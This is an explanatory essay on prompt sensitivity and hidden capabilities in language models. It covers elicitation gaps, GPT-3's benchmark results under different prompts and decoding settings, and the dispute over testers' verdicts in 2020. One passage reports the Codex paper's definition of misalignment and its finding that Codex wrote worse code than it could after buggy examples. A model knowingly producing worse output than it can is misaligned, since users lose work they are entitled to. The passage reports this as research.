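# Prompt sensitivity and the hidden capabilities of language models

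## What does it mean for a language model to have an ability it does not show?

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a language model's performance when the wording, format or order of its input changes but the task stays the same. It matters because people find out what these models can do by testing them, and every test uses some particular wording. Between 2020 and 2022, users and researchers kept finding that a better-written request, a different way of sampling answers or some written-out reasoning brought out abilities that earlier tests of the same models had missed. This led to the strong conclusion that a test can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. Whether that is right depends largely on what "has an ability" means, which is hard to define.

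### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a list of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. A decoding rule picks one token, the software adds it to the list, and the calculation repeats. The prompt is the text a user supplies at the beginning. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the prompt "What is 23 + 34?"

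A base model given an addition question may not answer it. Developers train a base model only to predict text, and text that opens with an addition question is often a worksheet, so a likely continuation is another addition question. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the same behaviour in GPT-3, the company's large base model of 2020. A user who asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well get back a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Marking that reply as a failure would hardly test whether GPT-3 can explain the moon landing.

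One remedy is to write a few solved sums above the question, so that continuing the pattern means answering it. This is few-shot prompting, and it does not change the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A prompt with no examples is zero-shot. Fine-tuning does change the weights, through further training on far less data than the original training used. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and rankings of answers, with less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. Raters preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's explanation was that fine-tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out through prompts alone. That is plausible, but it is an inference from the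 small training budget, and ratings of helpfulness do not measure any one ability.

Decoding matters too. The usual formula gives token *i* the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Suppose only two tokens are in play: the wrong answer 47, with a score of 2, and the right answer 57, with a score of 1. At T = 1 the model answers 57 about 27% of the time. At T = 0.2 it does so less than 1% of the time. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, it never does. The weights are the same in all three cases.

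Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that when an answer is several tokens long, greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can miss the answer to which the model gives the highest probability overall. Suppose a model has to name a city and gives "San" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, with "Diego" and "Francisco" equally likely to follow, and gives "Chicago" 0.4. Chicago is the most likely answer, at 0.4 against 0.3 each for San Diego and San Francisco, but greedy decoding starts with "San" and so cannot produce it.

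A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. For addition, the questions might be a thousand pairs of two-digit numbers to add, and the score might be the percentage of correct sums.

### What a score depends on

If a model scores 40% on a benchmark, the score depends on what the weights can produce, what the prompt and decoding rule bring out, and what the grader accepts as correct. Readers can easily mistake it for a measure of the weights alone.

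Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the function from a list of tokens to a list of scores. They treat the prompt, the sampling method and the software that cuts text into tokens as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where somebody is trying to tell Ming vases from forgeries. They admit that this choice is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. A customer who uses a model through a web page can vary only the prompt, so for that customer everything else could count as part of the model. The narrow definition is the useful one for asking what a model could do under better conditions.

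People often forget that a grader can mark a correct answer wrong. One that looks for the string "57" will reject "fifty-seven". Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates, but only because it had begun to format its code in a way that the scoring rule could not handle. For this sort of reason, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoided comparing text with text. Their benchmark, HumanEval, consists of 164 hand-written programming problems, and a program passes if it runs correctly on a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. When they also scored programs with BLEU, a standard measure of resemblance to a reference solution, the scores of working and broken programs overlapped heavily. Even with a good grader, the result on a single item is hard to interpret. A wrong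 answer may come from unstable generation or ambiguous wording, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation and not yet a diagnosis.

It takes more work to tell whether a wrong answer comes from the model's weights or from the prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, start with the trivia question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. If a model gets this wrong, its weights may contain no connection between the band and the club, or they may contain one that this question fails to elicit. The accuracy score is the same in both cases.

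The study tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia under two sets of conditions. In the first, a model was given the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had to either complete the passage or answer a question at the end. Success on either task counted as having the fact encoded. In the second, the model answered four questions without the passage, two in each direction (for example, from band to club and from club to band). The fact counted as known only if the model got all four right in most of its sampled answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had 95–98% of the facts encoded, yet could not recall 25–33% of facts when they had to answer directly. Across the study, letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know.

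Part of that gap arises because one success out of two is an easier standard to meet than four out of four, so even a merely erratic model would show a gap. The multiple-choice results are harder to explain this way. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, but they did just as well on reverse questions when they could pick the answer from a list.

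### The definition in the Codex paper

Chen and colleagues had already given a definition of capability that leaves room for such gaps. Their subject was Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub, and the definition sits in an appendix. A model is capable of a task X, Chen and colleagues write, if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity to perform task X". They offer two conditions, either of which is enough:

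- Somebody can get the model to do X by writing a better prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than the original training used, by operating on its insides ("model surgery"), or by some other technique that harnesses what is latent in the model and adds nothing new.
- There is another task Y that the model could not do without doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

Under the condition about Y, a model that reliably adds 23 and 34 must be able to add 3 and 4, even if it gets the question "What is 3 + 4?" wrong. But an outside observer rarely knows how the model gets to Y, and it might have memorised the two-digit sums whole. The condition about prompting and fine-tuning is weak for a different reason. It relies on the difference between harnessing an ability and adding one, and there is no agreement on where elicitation ends and teaching begins.

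The appendix says "possibly latent" because its definition of misalignment has to cover abilities that a model does not show. Alignment here means roughly whether a model does what its user wants. Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of A and capable of telling when the user wants which. If "capable" covered only what a model does by default, a model that never produced A would count as incapable of A, and its failure could never count as misalignment. They expected Codex to write worse code than it could when the prompt contained bad code, because its training had taught it to continue the prompt plausibly, and the plausible continuation of bad code is more bad code.

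Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 158 programming problems. Before each problem, they placed three correct solved examples, three solved examples with a subtle bug in each, or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Each model's weights, problems and unit tests stayed the same, so its score after buggy examples cannot have been the best it could do. Chen and colleagues consider whether unfamiliar input might simply have thrown the model off, but think this unlikely because GitHub is full of code with such bugs. Their argument about the training data seems fair, though they did not test it.

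Elicitation is any effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the best that anyone could obtain from the same model. In the Codex experiment, the gap was at least the difference in performance between the two kinds of prompt. It may have been larger, since nobody knows whether three correct examples make the best prompt.

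Both of the definition's conditions are sufficient conditions, so a tester can use them to conclude that a model has an ability. The definition has no matching rule for concluding that a model lacks one. Even after twenty prompts have failed, the twenty-first might work.

We can also be too quick to credit a model with an ability. One HumanEval problem calls for a function that undoes a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three, and a single sample from Codex passed the tests with a probability of 0.005, or one in 200. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. Given enough time, it would produce any answer, but nobody would credit it with abilities for that. Codex did far better than chance, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce a particular two-token answer about once in 2.5 billion tries,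 and a working function is much longer than two tokens. How reliable a model must be to count as capable depends on the use. A programmer wants the function on the first try, but for something like hate speech, Harding and Sharadin allow that a single situation that produces it may be cause for concern.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a capability as present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the questions and prompts change slightly. It still distinguishes a latent capability, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring out, from an absent one, which takes explicit training. Chen and colleagues would call a model capable if it needed a little fine-tuning before it could do a task, but under the stricter definition that model lacks the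 capability.

One finding is hard to fit to either definition. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal states whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. Something in the weights evidently favours the right answer. But recognising a supplied answer is a weaker ability than producing one, and the classifier was itself trained. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the right prompt or context could bring such facts out. Until someone finds that prompt, it seems premature to say that the model can answer the question.

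### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in linguistics in the 1960s, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged people who compare humans with machines to do the same. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate the verb. Infants watching a puppet show stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity. Poor motor control is therefore a better explanation than ignorance for why they drop their favourite toys.

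Firestone also gives an example in which an ability seems to be missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not start speaking English, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers placed a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. Firestone says that with the obvious obstacle removed, we can feel safer in concluding that the ability is missing. We still can't be certain, because there might have been another obstacle that nobody thought of.

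Firestone wrote mostly about image recognition. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They complain that researchers routinely warn that a model can score well without being competent, but rarely that a competent model can score badly. To avoid talking about what a machine "knows", they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

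A good example concerns nested sentences, in which a verb has to agree with a subject several clauses back. Lakretz and colleagues had found that humans handled these better than language models did. Lampinen then noticed that the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had been tested zero-shot. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the humans had seen.

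A correct answer does not prove that a model has the ability being tested. If a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct but will not be evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin propose checking that the answer changes when 23 is changed to 24 and stays the same when "+" is replaced with "plus". Passing both checks is much better evidence of the ability than a correct answer alone, and the same method helps detect when a model has memorised the test.

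No comparable check exists for failures, and the analogy with infants is weaker here. Everyone agrees that motor control is not part of understanding gravity, but for language models, people disagree about what counts as an obstacle and what counts as part of the ability. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that models could match or beat average humans at letter-string analogies, such as working out what happens to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf agree with the reply and call the counting an auxiliary task demand, meaning one that hinders performance but is not part of the ability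 being tested. They may be right, but anyone determined to defend an ability can call whatever went wrong auxiliary, so the defence is convincing only if the model succeeds once someone removes the demand.

Most failed tests never get that treatment. Somebody writes a prompt, reads a wrong answer and records a zero. The cause may be the model's weights, but it may just as easily be the wording of the prompt, the sampling or the grader. How much can anyone learn about the model from a failed test?

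## What did the GPT-3 paper measure, and what did its prompts miss?

GPT-3 is a good case to study because other people soon reran some of its failed tests with different prompts and got different results. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported the original tests in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which OpenAI published in May 2020. They trained eight models of the same design, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest.

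### One model for every task

At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each task, on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of solved examples. This produced high scores, but each new task needed a new dataset, and the model could pick up quirks of that dataset that had nothing to do with the task. Brown and colleagues instead tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights, and put everything about each task into the prompt.

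"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 zero-shot (with no solved examples), one-shot (with one) and few-shot, with as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once, usually 10 to 100. The researchers drew the examples at random from the task's training questions, and where a dataset had spare questions, they used them to choose the number of examples before the final test. The paper acknowledges that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include.

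The LAMBADA benchmark shows how much this can matter. The task is to predict the last word of a passage. A base model has no way of knowing that the passage must end there, so it may well produce a sensible word that carries the sentence on. Brown and colleagues therefore turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions:

> Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob

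The prompt contained a series of example passages, each with a blank, an arrow and the answer, followed by the test passage with no answer after its arrow. GPT-3 got 86.4% right with this prompt, compared with 76.2% when it had no examples and just continued the passage. The previous best model had scored 68.0%. But the same change of format lowered the accuracy of the smallest of the eight models by almost 20 percentage points, so there was no neutral prompt for comparing it with GPT-3.

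GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA and three sets of factual questions were as follows (percentage correct):

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

GPT-3 had to answer the factual questions without looking anything up. On TriviaQA, even with no examples in the prompt, it beat the best fine-tuned model under the same restriction, which scored 60.5%. On WebQuestions, adding examples raised its score from about 14% to over 41%. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they probably didn't supply the missing facts. A zero-shot test alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how many of the questions GPT-3 could answer. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of the expected answers,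 were unlike most of its training data.

For most tasks, the gain from examples grew with the size of the model. Brown and colleagues thought this might mean that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. A bug had left some benchmark questions in the training data, but they found this made little difference to most scores.

### Arithmetic and the commas

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved all the two-digit addition problems and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. It solved 98.9% of two-digit subtraction problems and 94.2% of three-digit ones. Accuracy fell to about a quarter on four-digit problems and about a tenth on five-digit problems.

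GPT-3 works on tokens rather than digits, and its tokenizer splits numbers unevenly. According to the blog post *bpe blues +*, 95.7% of four-digit numbers become two tokens, 2.0% become one and 2.4% become three. Two numbers of the same length can be split in different places, which must make it harder to line up their columns. The drop in accuracy from three-digit to five-digit addition is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-3 never learned to carry than it would be for a child, who can add numbers of either length in the same way after learning the procedure.

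In the summer of 2020, users reported that GPT-3's arithmetic improved a lot when they wrote numbers with commas, as in 12,345. The report seems to originate in *commas_vs_ints_davinci2B.ipynb*, a notebook that brockmanmatt (2020) posted on 8 August. It makes sense that commas would help, because they split every long number at the same places. But MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describe a version of Codex that could add when given a few examples but failed when the testers put separators in the numbers. Since that was a different model, the original report may still be right about GPT-3. The report is a promising lead, but weak evidence that GPT-3 had a hidden ability to add.

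Users also got better results by having GPT-3 work through multiplication in steps. Tokenization can't fully explain why accuracy falls as numbers get longer. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still become less accurate with longer numbers when they add without tools, and most of their mistakes come from misaligning digits or failing to carry.

### Word in Context

GPT-3's most surprising failure was on Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The word "admit", for example, has different senses in "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors". GPT-3 scored about 50%, which is chance level. BERT, a far smaller Google model from 2018, scores about 69% after simple fine-tuning. It would be odd if a model that could use these words correctly in its own writing could not distinguish their senses at all.

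GPT-3 could do better than chance if it wrote down what the word meant in each sentence before comparing the meanings. *Re-Running Word in Context*, the notes to a later set of code, trace this method to a 2020 post on an obscure wiki. In a run from August of that year, the first prompt presented each sentence as something Tom had said, and GPT-3 filled in what Tom meant by the word. It explained "play" as performing or acting in "This speech didn't play well with the American public", and as competing in "Play football". A second prompt contained some solved comparisons and the two explanations, and GPT-3 had to judge whether the explanations meant the same thing. For "play", it correctly answered no. The method got 69% of the benchmark's 638 development questions right.

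Brockman (2023), in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*, tried again with a single prompt. (Davinci was OpenAI's name for the largest GPT-3 model.) The prompt contained ten examples, each stating the two meanings before the answer. The original model scored 60% with the examples in plain text, 57% in JSON (a data format) and 55% when they looked like computer code. With the code prompt and no examples, it scored 47%.

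The title slightly overstates the result. A score of 60% is far from mastery of the task, and it is lower than the 69% from 2020, presumably because the prompts differed. But it is very unlikely to be luck, because random guessing on 638 yes-or-no questions would give a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which puts 60% about five standard deviations above chance. GPT-3 had some ability to tell the senses apart, and the original prompt had brought out none of it. Text-davinci-003, a later model in the series, reached 69%, although Brockman warns that the benchmark may have been in its training data.

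### A plainer prompt for translation

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) ran the best-known retest, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They had two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, translate a standard set of French sentences into English. They believed the models had 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights, respectively. They first reran OpenAI's prompts as closely as they could. Then they tried a very simple prompt, with "French:" and the sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. A third prompt introduced the sentence as a phrase that a masterful translator was about to translate flawlessly.

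They scored the translations with BLEU, the measure of resemblance to a reference text that had worked so badly for programs. Higher is better:

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
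| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's prompt with ten, by 33.3 to 27.9. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points. On Babbage, the colon prompt did slightly worse than OpenAI's ten-example prompt, but the translator prompt did slightly better.

The retest shows that the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot score was much too low. OpenAI had reported 22.4 for the larger model, which has 13 billion weights, but it scored 33.3 with a prompt that added only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, to the French sentence. That is still below the paper's best result, 38.3, which the same model reached with 64 examples. The public service didn't allow Reynolds and McDonell to send that many. Their reruns of OpenAI's prompts also mostly scored lower than the published figures, perhaps because the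 service had changed. The retest covered one language pair on two models. Reynolds and McDonell report that most of the paper's worst zero-shot prompts were easy to improve, especially for question answering, but they worked out only translation in detail.

Adding a single example made the colon prompt perform worse. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that the model had treated the example as the start of a story and the new sentence as its continuation. The order and format of a prompt have many similar effects.

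*larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes a follow-up in which janus, another writer on prompting, examined the outputs behind the low scores. When the zero-shot prompt failed, the model often didn't attempt a translation and instead produced an empty line or more French. A model that translates everything badly can get the same BLEU score on a dataset as one that translates half the sentences well and ignores the rest. Janus's experiments suggested that GPT-3 was closer to the second, and that examples mainly made it more likely to attempt a translation.

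### Do examples teach a task or locate it?

Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples in a few-shot prompt often indicate which task the model should do, rather than teaching it how. They call this task location. Ten pairs of sentences, for instance, don't contain enough French to teach the vocabulary or the grammar, so the model must already have both. If they are right, examples are only one way to specify a task, and a clear description or a suggestive layout may work just as well.

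The GPT-3 paper's title calls language models "few-shot learners", and its text uses the term "meta-learning". But in a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that they mean these terms to cover both learning a new task and recognising one from training.

nost shared the suspicion and used it to question what the paper's scores could show about scale. A few-shot score depends on whether the model can guess what the tester wants, and also on whether it can do it. Larger models improve at both, but people tend to credit the whole improvement to the second. A bad prompt can therefore make every model look less able than it is, and also make the benefit of scale look greater than it is. Janus had found that larger models get more out of a zero-shot prompt too, so their larger gain from examples is not obviously a special talent for learning.

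On most of the paper's tasks, nost points out, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, similarly matched GPT-3's few-shot performance with far smaller models by rewriting the inputs as fill-in-the-blank questions and training on them. So either GPT-3 could do much more than its few-shot scores showed, or its extra weights added very little. In July 2021, nost thought that nobody knew which was true, and that no amount of prompting would settle it. Animal researchers put food at the end of a maze to give the animal a reason to show what it can do. Fine-tuning would do the same for a language model by giving it a direct signal of what the tester wants.

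By November, nost had retracted the claim that nobody knew. P-tuning, which trains the prompt instead of having a person write it, had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. But nost still knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, which was the most important comparison.

In the comments under nost's post, janus described a result that is hard to explain as learning from examples. GPT-3 sorted 28% of lists of five integers correctly when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, and 50% when it was given ten solved examples. With a prompt written like Python documentation and no examples, it got 76% right. The documentation contained no extra information about how to sort. Janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort lists like these and that the other prompts failed to bring out the ability.

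In reply, nost doubted that GPT-3 had a general sorting procedure for a prompt to reach. GPT-3 had probably absorbed many programming tutorials that showed short lists before and after sorting, and a prompt that looked like a tutorial could draw on them. That would explain why success depended so heavily on the setting. The two accounts make different predictions about long lists and unusual items, where memories of tutorials should help little, but neither side reported testing them. Both agree that changing the prompt's wording raised the score from 28% to 76%.

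### Examples with the wrong answers

If a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt, wrong examples should make it perform worse. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 26 datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers normally put 16 solved examples in the prompt, then replaced the correct answers with random picks from the available options. They tested six models, including GPT-3, and scored each in two ways, which they counted as 12 models. Because of cost, they ran GPT-3 on only six datasets.

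Putting random answers in the examples lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random answers still did much better than prompts with no examples.

In a task with two options, about half of the random answers will be correct, so this test is less strict than it sounds. Min and colleagues also tested two of the smaller models with examples whose answers were all wrong. In three of the four combinations of model and task type, the examples kept at least 92% of their benefit. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10 points but remained better than with no examples.

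Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Replacing the answer options with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer directly. When the examples no longer paired texts with answers, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. So the models relied on the examples to show what the texts look like, what answers are possible and how to lay them out. They seem to have already learned most of the connection between text and answer, for instance that a review containing "superb" is probably positive.

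This supports task location, and Min and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell in its favour, but they still think examples are the clearest way to specify a task. They also infer that if the examples don't teach the connection, few-shot prompting may not work at all for a task whose connection is missing from the weights.

But all of their tasks were familiar kinds of classification or multiple choice, and some effects were much larger than the average. On one set of financial news phrases, a model called GPT-J scored nearly 14 points lower with random answers. Kim and colleagues soon found that reversing the answers, rather than randomising them, lowered classification performance substantially.

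In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave models of several sizes examples with swapped labels, so that positive reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the largest tended to follow the swapped ones. The largest could also use labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". A model can learn which of those two stands for a positive review only from the examples, though it can still use what it already knows about what a positive review is. Few-shot examples can therefore teach a large model a new rule, but this isn't evidence that they taught GPT-3 French.

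## Why did testers of GPT-3 reach opposite verdicts in 2020?

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected outsiders access to GPT-3 through an online service. Some of them soon wrote that it had common sense, though it was patchy. By late August two critics had written in *MIT Technology Review* that it had no idea what it was talking about. Both sides had seen the model give sensible answers and ridiculous ones, sometimes to nearly the same prompt, but they disagreed about how much a ridiculous answer proves.

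### How many eyes does the sun have?

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to GPT-3, asked how close it was to passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. He began every session with the prompt that OpenAI suggested for this purpose, which consisted of five factual questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, and their correct answers.

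GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions. It answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. It got four out of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Then Lacker asked questions that nobody would normally ask. GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. It also answered yes when he asked whether it understood these questions.

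Lacker advised judges in a Turing test to include some nonsense questions, but was cautious about interpreting the answers. He linked to users who had already fixed failures on such questions by changing the prompt. OpenAI's prompt contained no nonsense questions, and every question in it got a straight answer, so the most natural continuation was another straight answer.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI wrote one of the fixes, an introduction to the prompt that described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, followed by two examples of nonsense. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, GPT-3 now replied "yo be real". The writer Gwern Branwen called prompts like this "uncertainty prompts".

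Cammarata said he had tried only a few prompts and might have been lucky. So Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3*, a collection of blog posts, tested the idea with more examples in the prompt and the temperature at 0. GPT-3 called out 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven mistakes were on questions that no one could answer, such as one asking for Larry Page's Gmail password, to which "yo be real" is a reasonable reply.

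The score is a little generous. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. After two sensible ones were added, GPT-3 accepted the question, and it counted as a success. Sabeti also tried eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense in the prompt, and GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" These did not count towards the total. GPT-3 was evidently responding to some of the words in the examples, but it can't have relied on them alone, because it accepted a question about how many eyes a spider has and rejected the same question about a foot.

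The argument resumed in 2022, when *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (rictic, 2022) used a similar prompt to defend a newer version of GPT-3. Davis (2022) suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. To check, he told it to say "I don't know" to meaningful questions that it couldn't answer. It still said "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, an odd but meaningful question. It said it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged it better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

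### The 157 tests

The two critics in *MIT Technology Review* were Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 tests. Most are brief stories that stop at a point where continuing them requires common sense. In one, a dining table is wider than the doorway it has to go through. In another, a lawyer due in court finds that his suit is stained but his bathing suit is clean.

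Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers (nearly right or barely possible). They rightly call these totals "essentially meaningless". They had picked problems they expected to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon (a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3), and dropped every problem the game handled reasonably, without keeping a record. The list also contains near-duplicates. It therefore can't show how often GPT-3 would fail on a fair sample.

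AI Dungeon was a poor stand-in for GPT-3. The list was filtered to problems the game had failed, yet GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the runs. Some of the difference is luck, since a model that samples at random may fail a problem once and solve it on another try. But the game's developers had also fine-tuned their model on adventure stories, and players could not control the whole prompt or the sampling.

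Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice. The first run was at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. The second used the settings that he preferred for his own work, a temperature of 0.7 with one adjustment that cut off the least likely tokens and another that discouraged repetition. Marcus and Davis give no separate totals for the two, so the figures below are a fresh count of their labels and not a result they reported:

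| Setting | Success | Failure | Flawed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 48 | 29 | 5 | 59% |
| Summers-Stay's settings | 23 | 41 | 11 | 31% |

By the same count, 75 prompts were run both at temperature 0 and at the other settings. GPT-3 succeeded at both on 18 of them, only at temperature 0 on 27, only at the other settings on 5, and at neither on 25. Although the weights and prompts were the same, a tester who used only temperature 0 would have reported that GPT-3 passed most of a set built to defeat it, while one who used only the other settings would have reported that it passed fewer than a third.

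Part of this gap may come from the grading. At the higher temperature, GPT-3 often began well and then lost marks for a bizarre second sentence. At temperature 0 it tended to repeat the prompt instead, which Marcus and Davis chose not to penalize. Still, 27 to 5 is too lopsided to be due to chance.

*GPT-3, Bloviator*, the magazine article by Marcus and Davis, printed six of the failures without giving the temperature settings. For two of the six, the other setting had produced a continuation that Marcus and Davis themselves marked as a success. In the example about a table, GPT-3 wrote about sawing the door in half at temperature 0, but suggested taking the table apart at the higher temperature. In the other example, somebody stirs a glass of lemonade with a cigarette. The article quotes the high-temperature continuation, which digresses into the founding of the Cremation Association of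 North America. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis linked to the complete list, so they weren't hiding anything, but someone who read only the article would not have guessed that GPT-3 had succeeded on these two examples at the other setting.

Even an invisible typing mistake could change GPT-3's answer. One prompt about jury selection accidentally ended with a space, and GPT-3 produced garbled arithmetic. Without the space, it correctly worked out that releasing 38 of 60 potential jurors leaves 22.

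In the prompt for the best-known failure, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything because you have a cold, and drink it because you are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis had also tried bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice, and at temperature 0 the drinker ended up in hospital each time. They marked those three answers as successes. That seems too generous, because a model that predicts disaster whatever goes into the glass has not shown that it knows bleach is poisonous. It fails the sort of check that Harding and Sharadin propose, in which the answer has to change when the relevant detail does.

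The prompt is also somewhat misleading. A person writing this story would mention the cold for a reason, most obviously so that the narrator misses a warning smell. Many people asked to continue the story might poison the narrator too. If so, the death shows that GPT-3 can follow the conventions of fiction, but it doesn't show what GPT-3 would have said about grape juice if asked directly.

### Presence but not absence

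Gwern Branwen had used GPT-3 since June 2020, mainly to write poems and parodies, and kept finding that other people's failed prompts worked after some changes. Gwern put the lesson in a slogan: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Spelled out, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. What GPT-3 writes depends on the prompt, the examples and the sampling settings, as well as on what it has learned.
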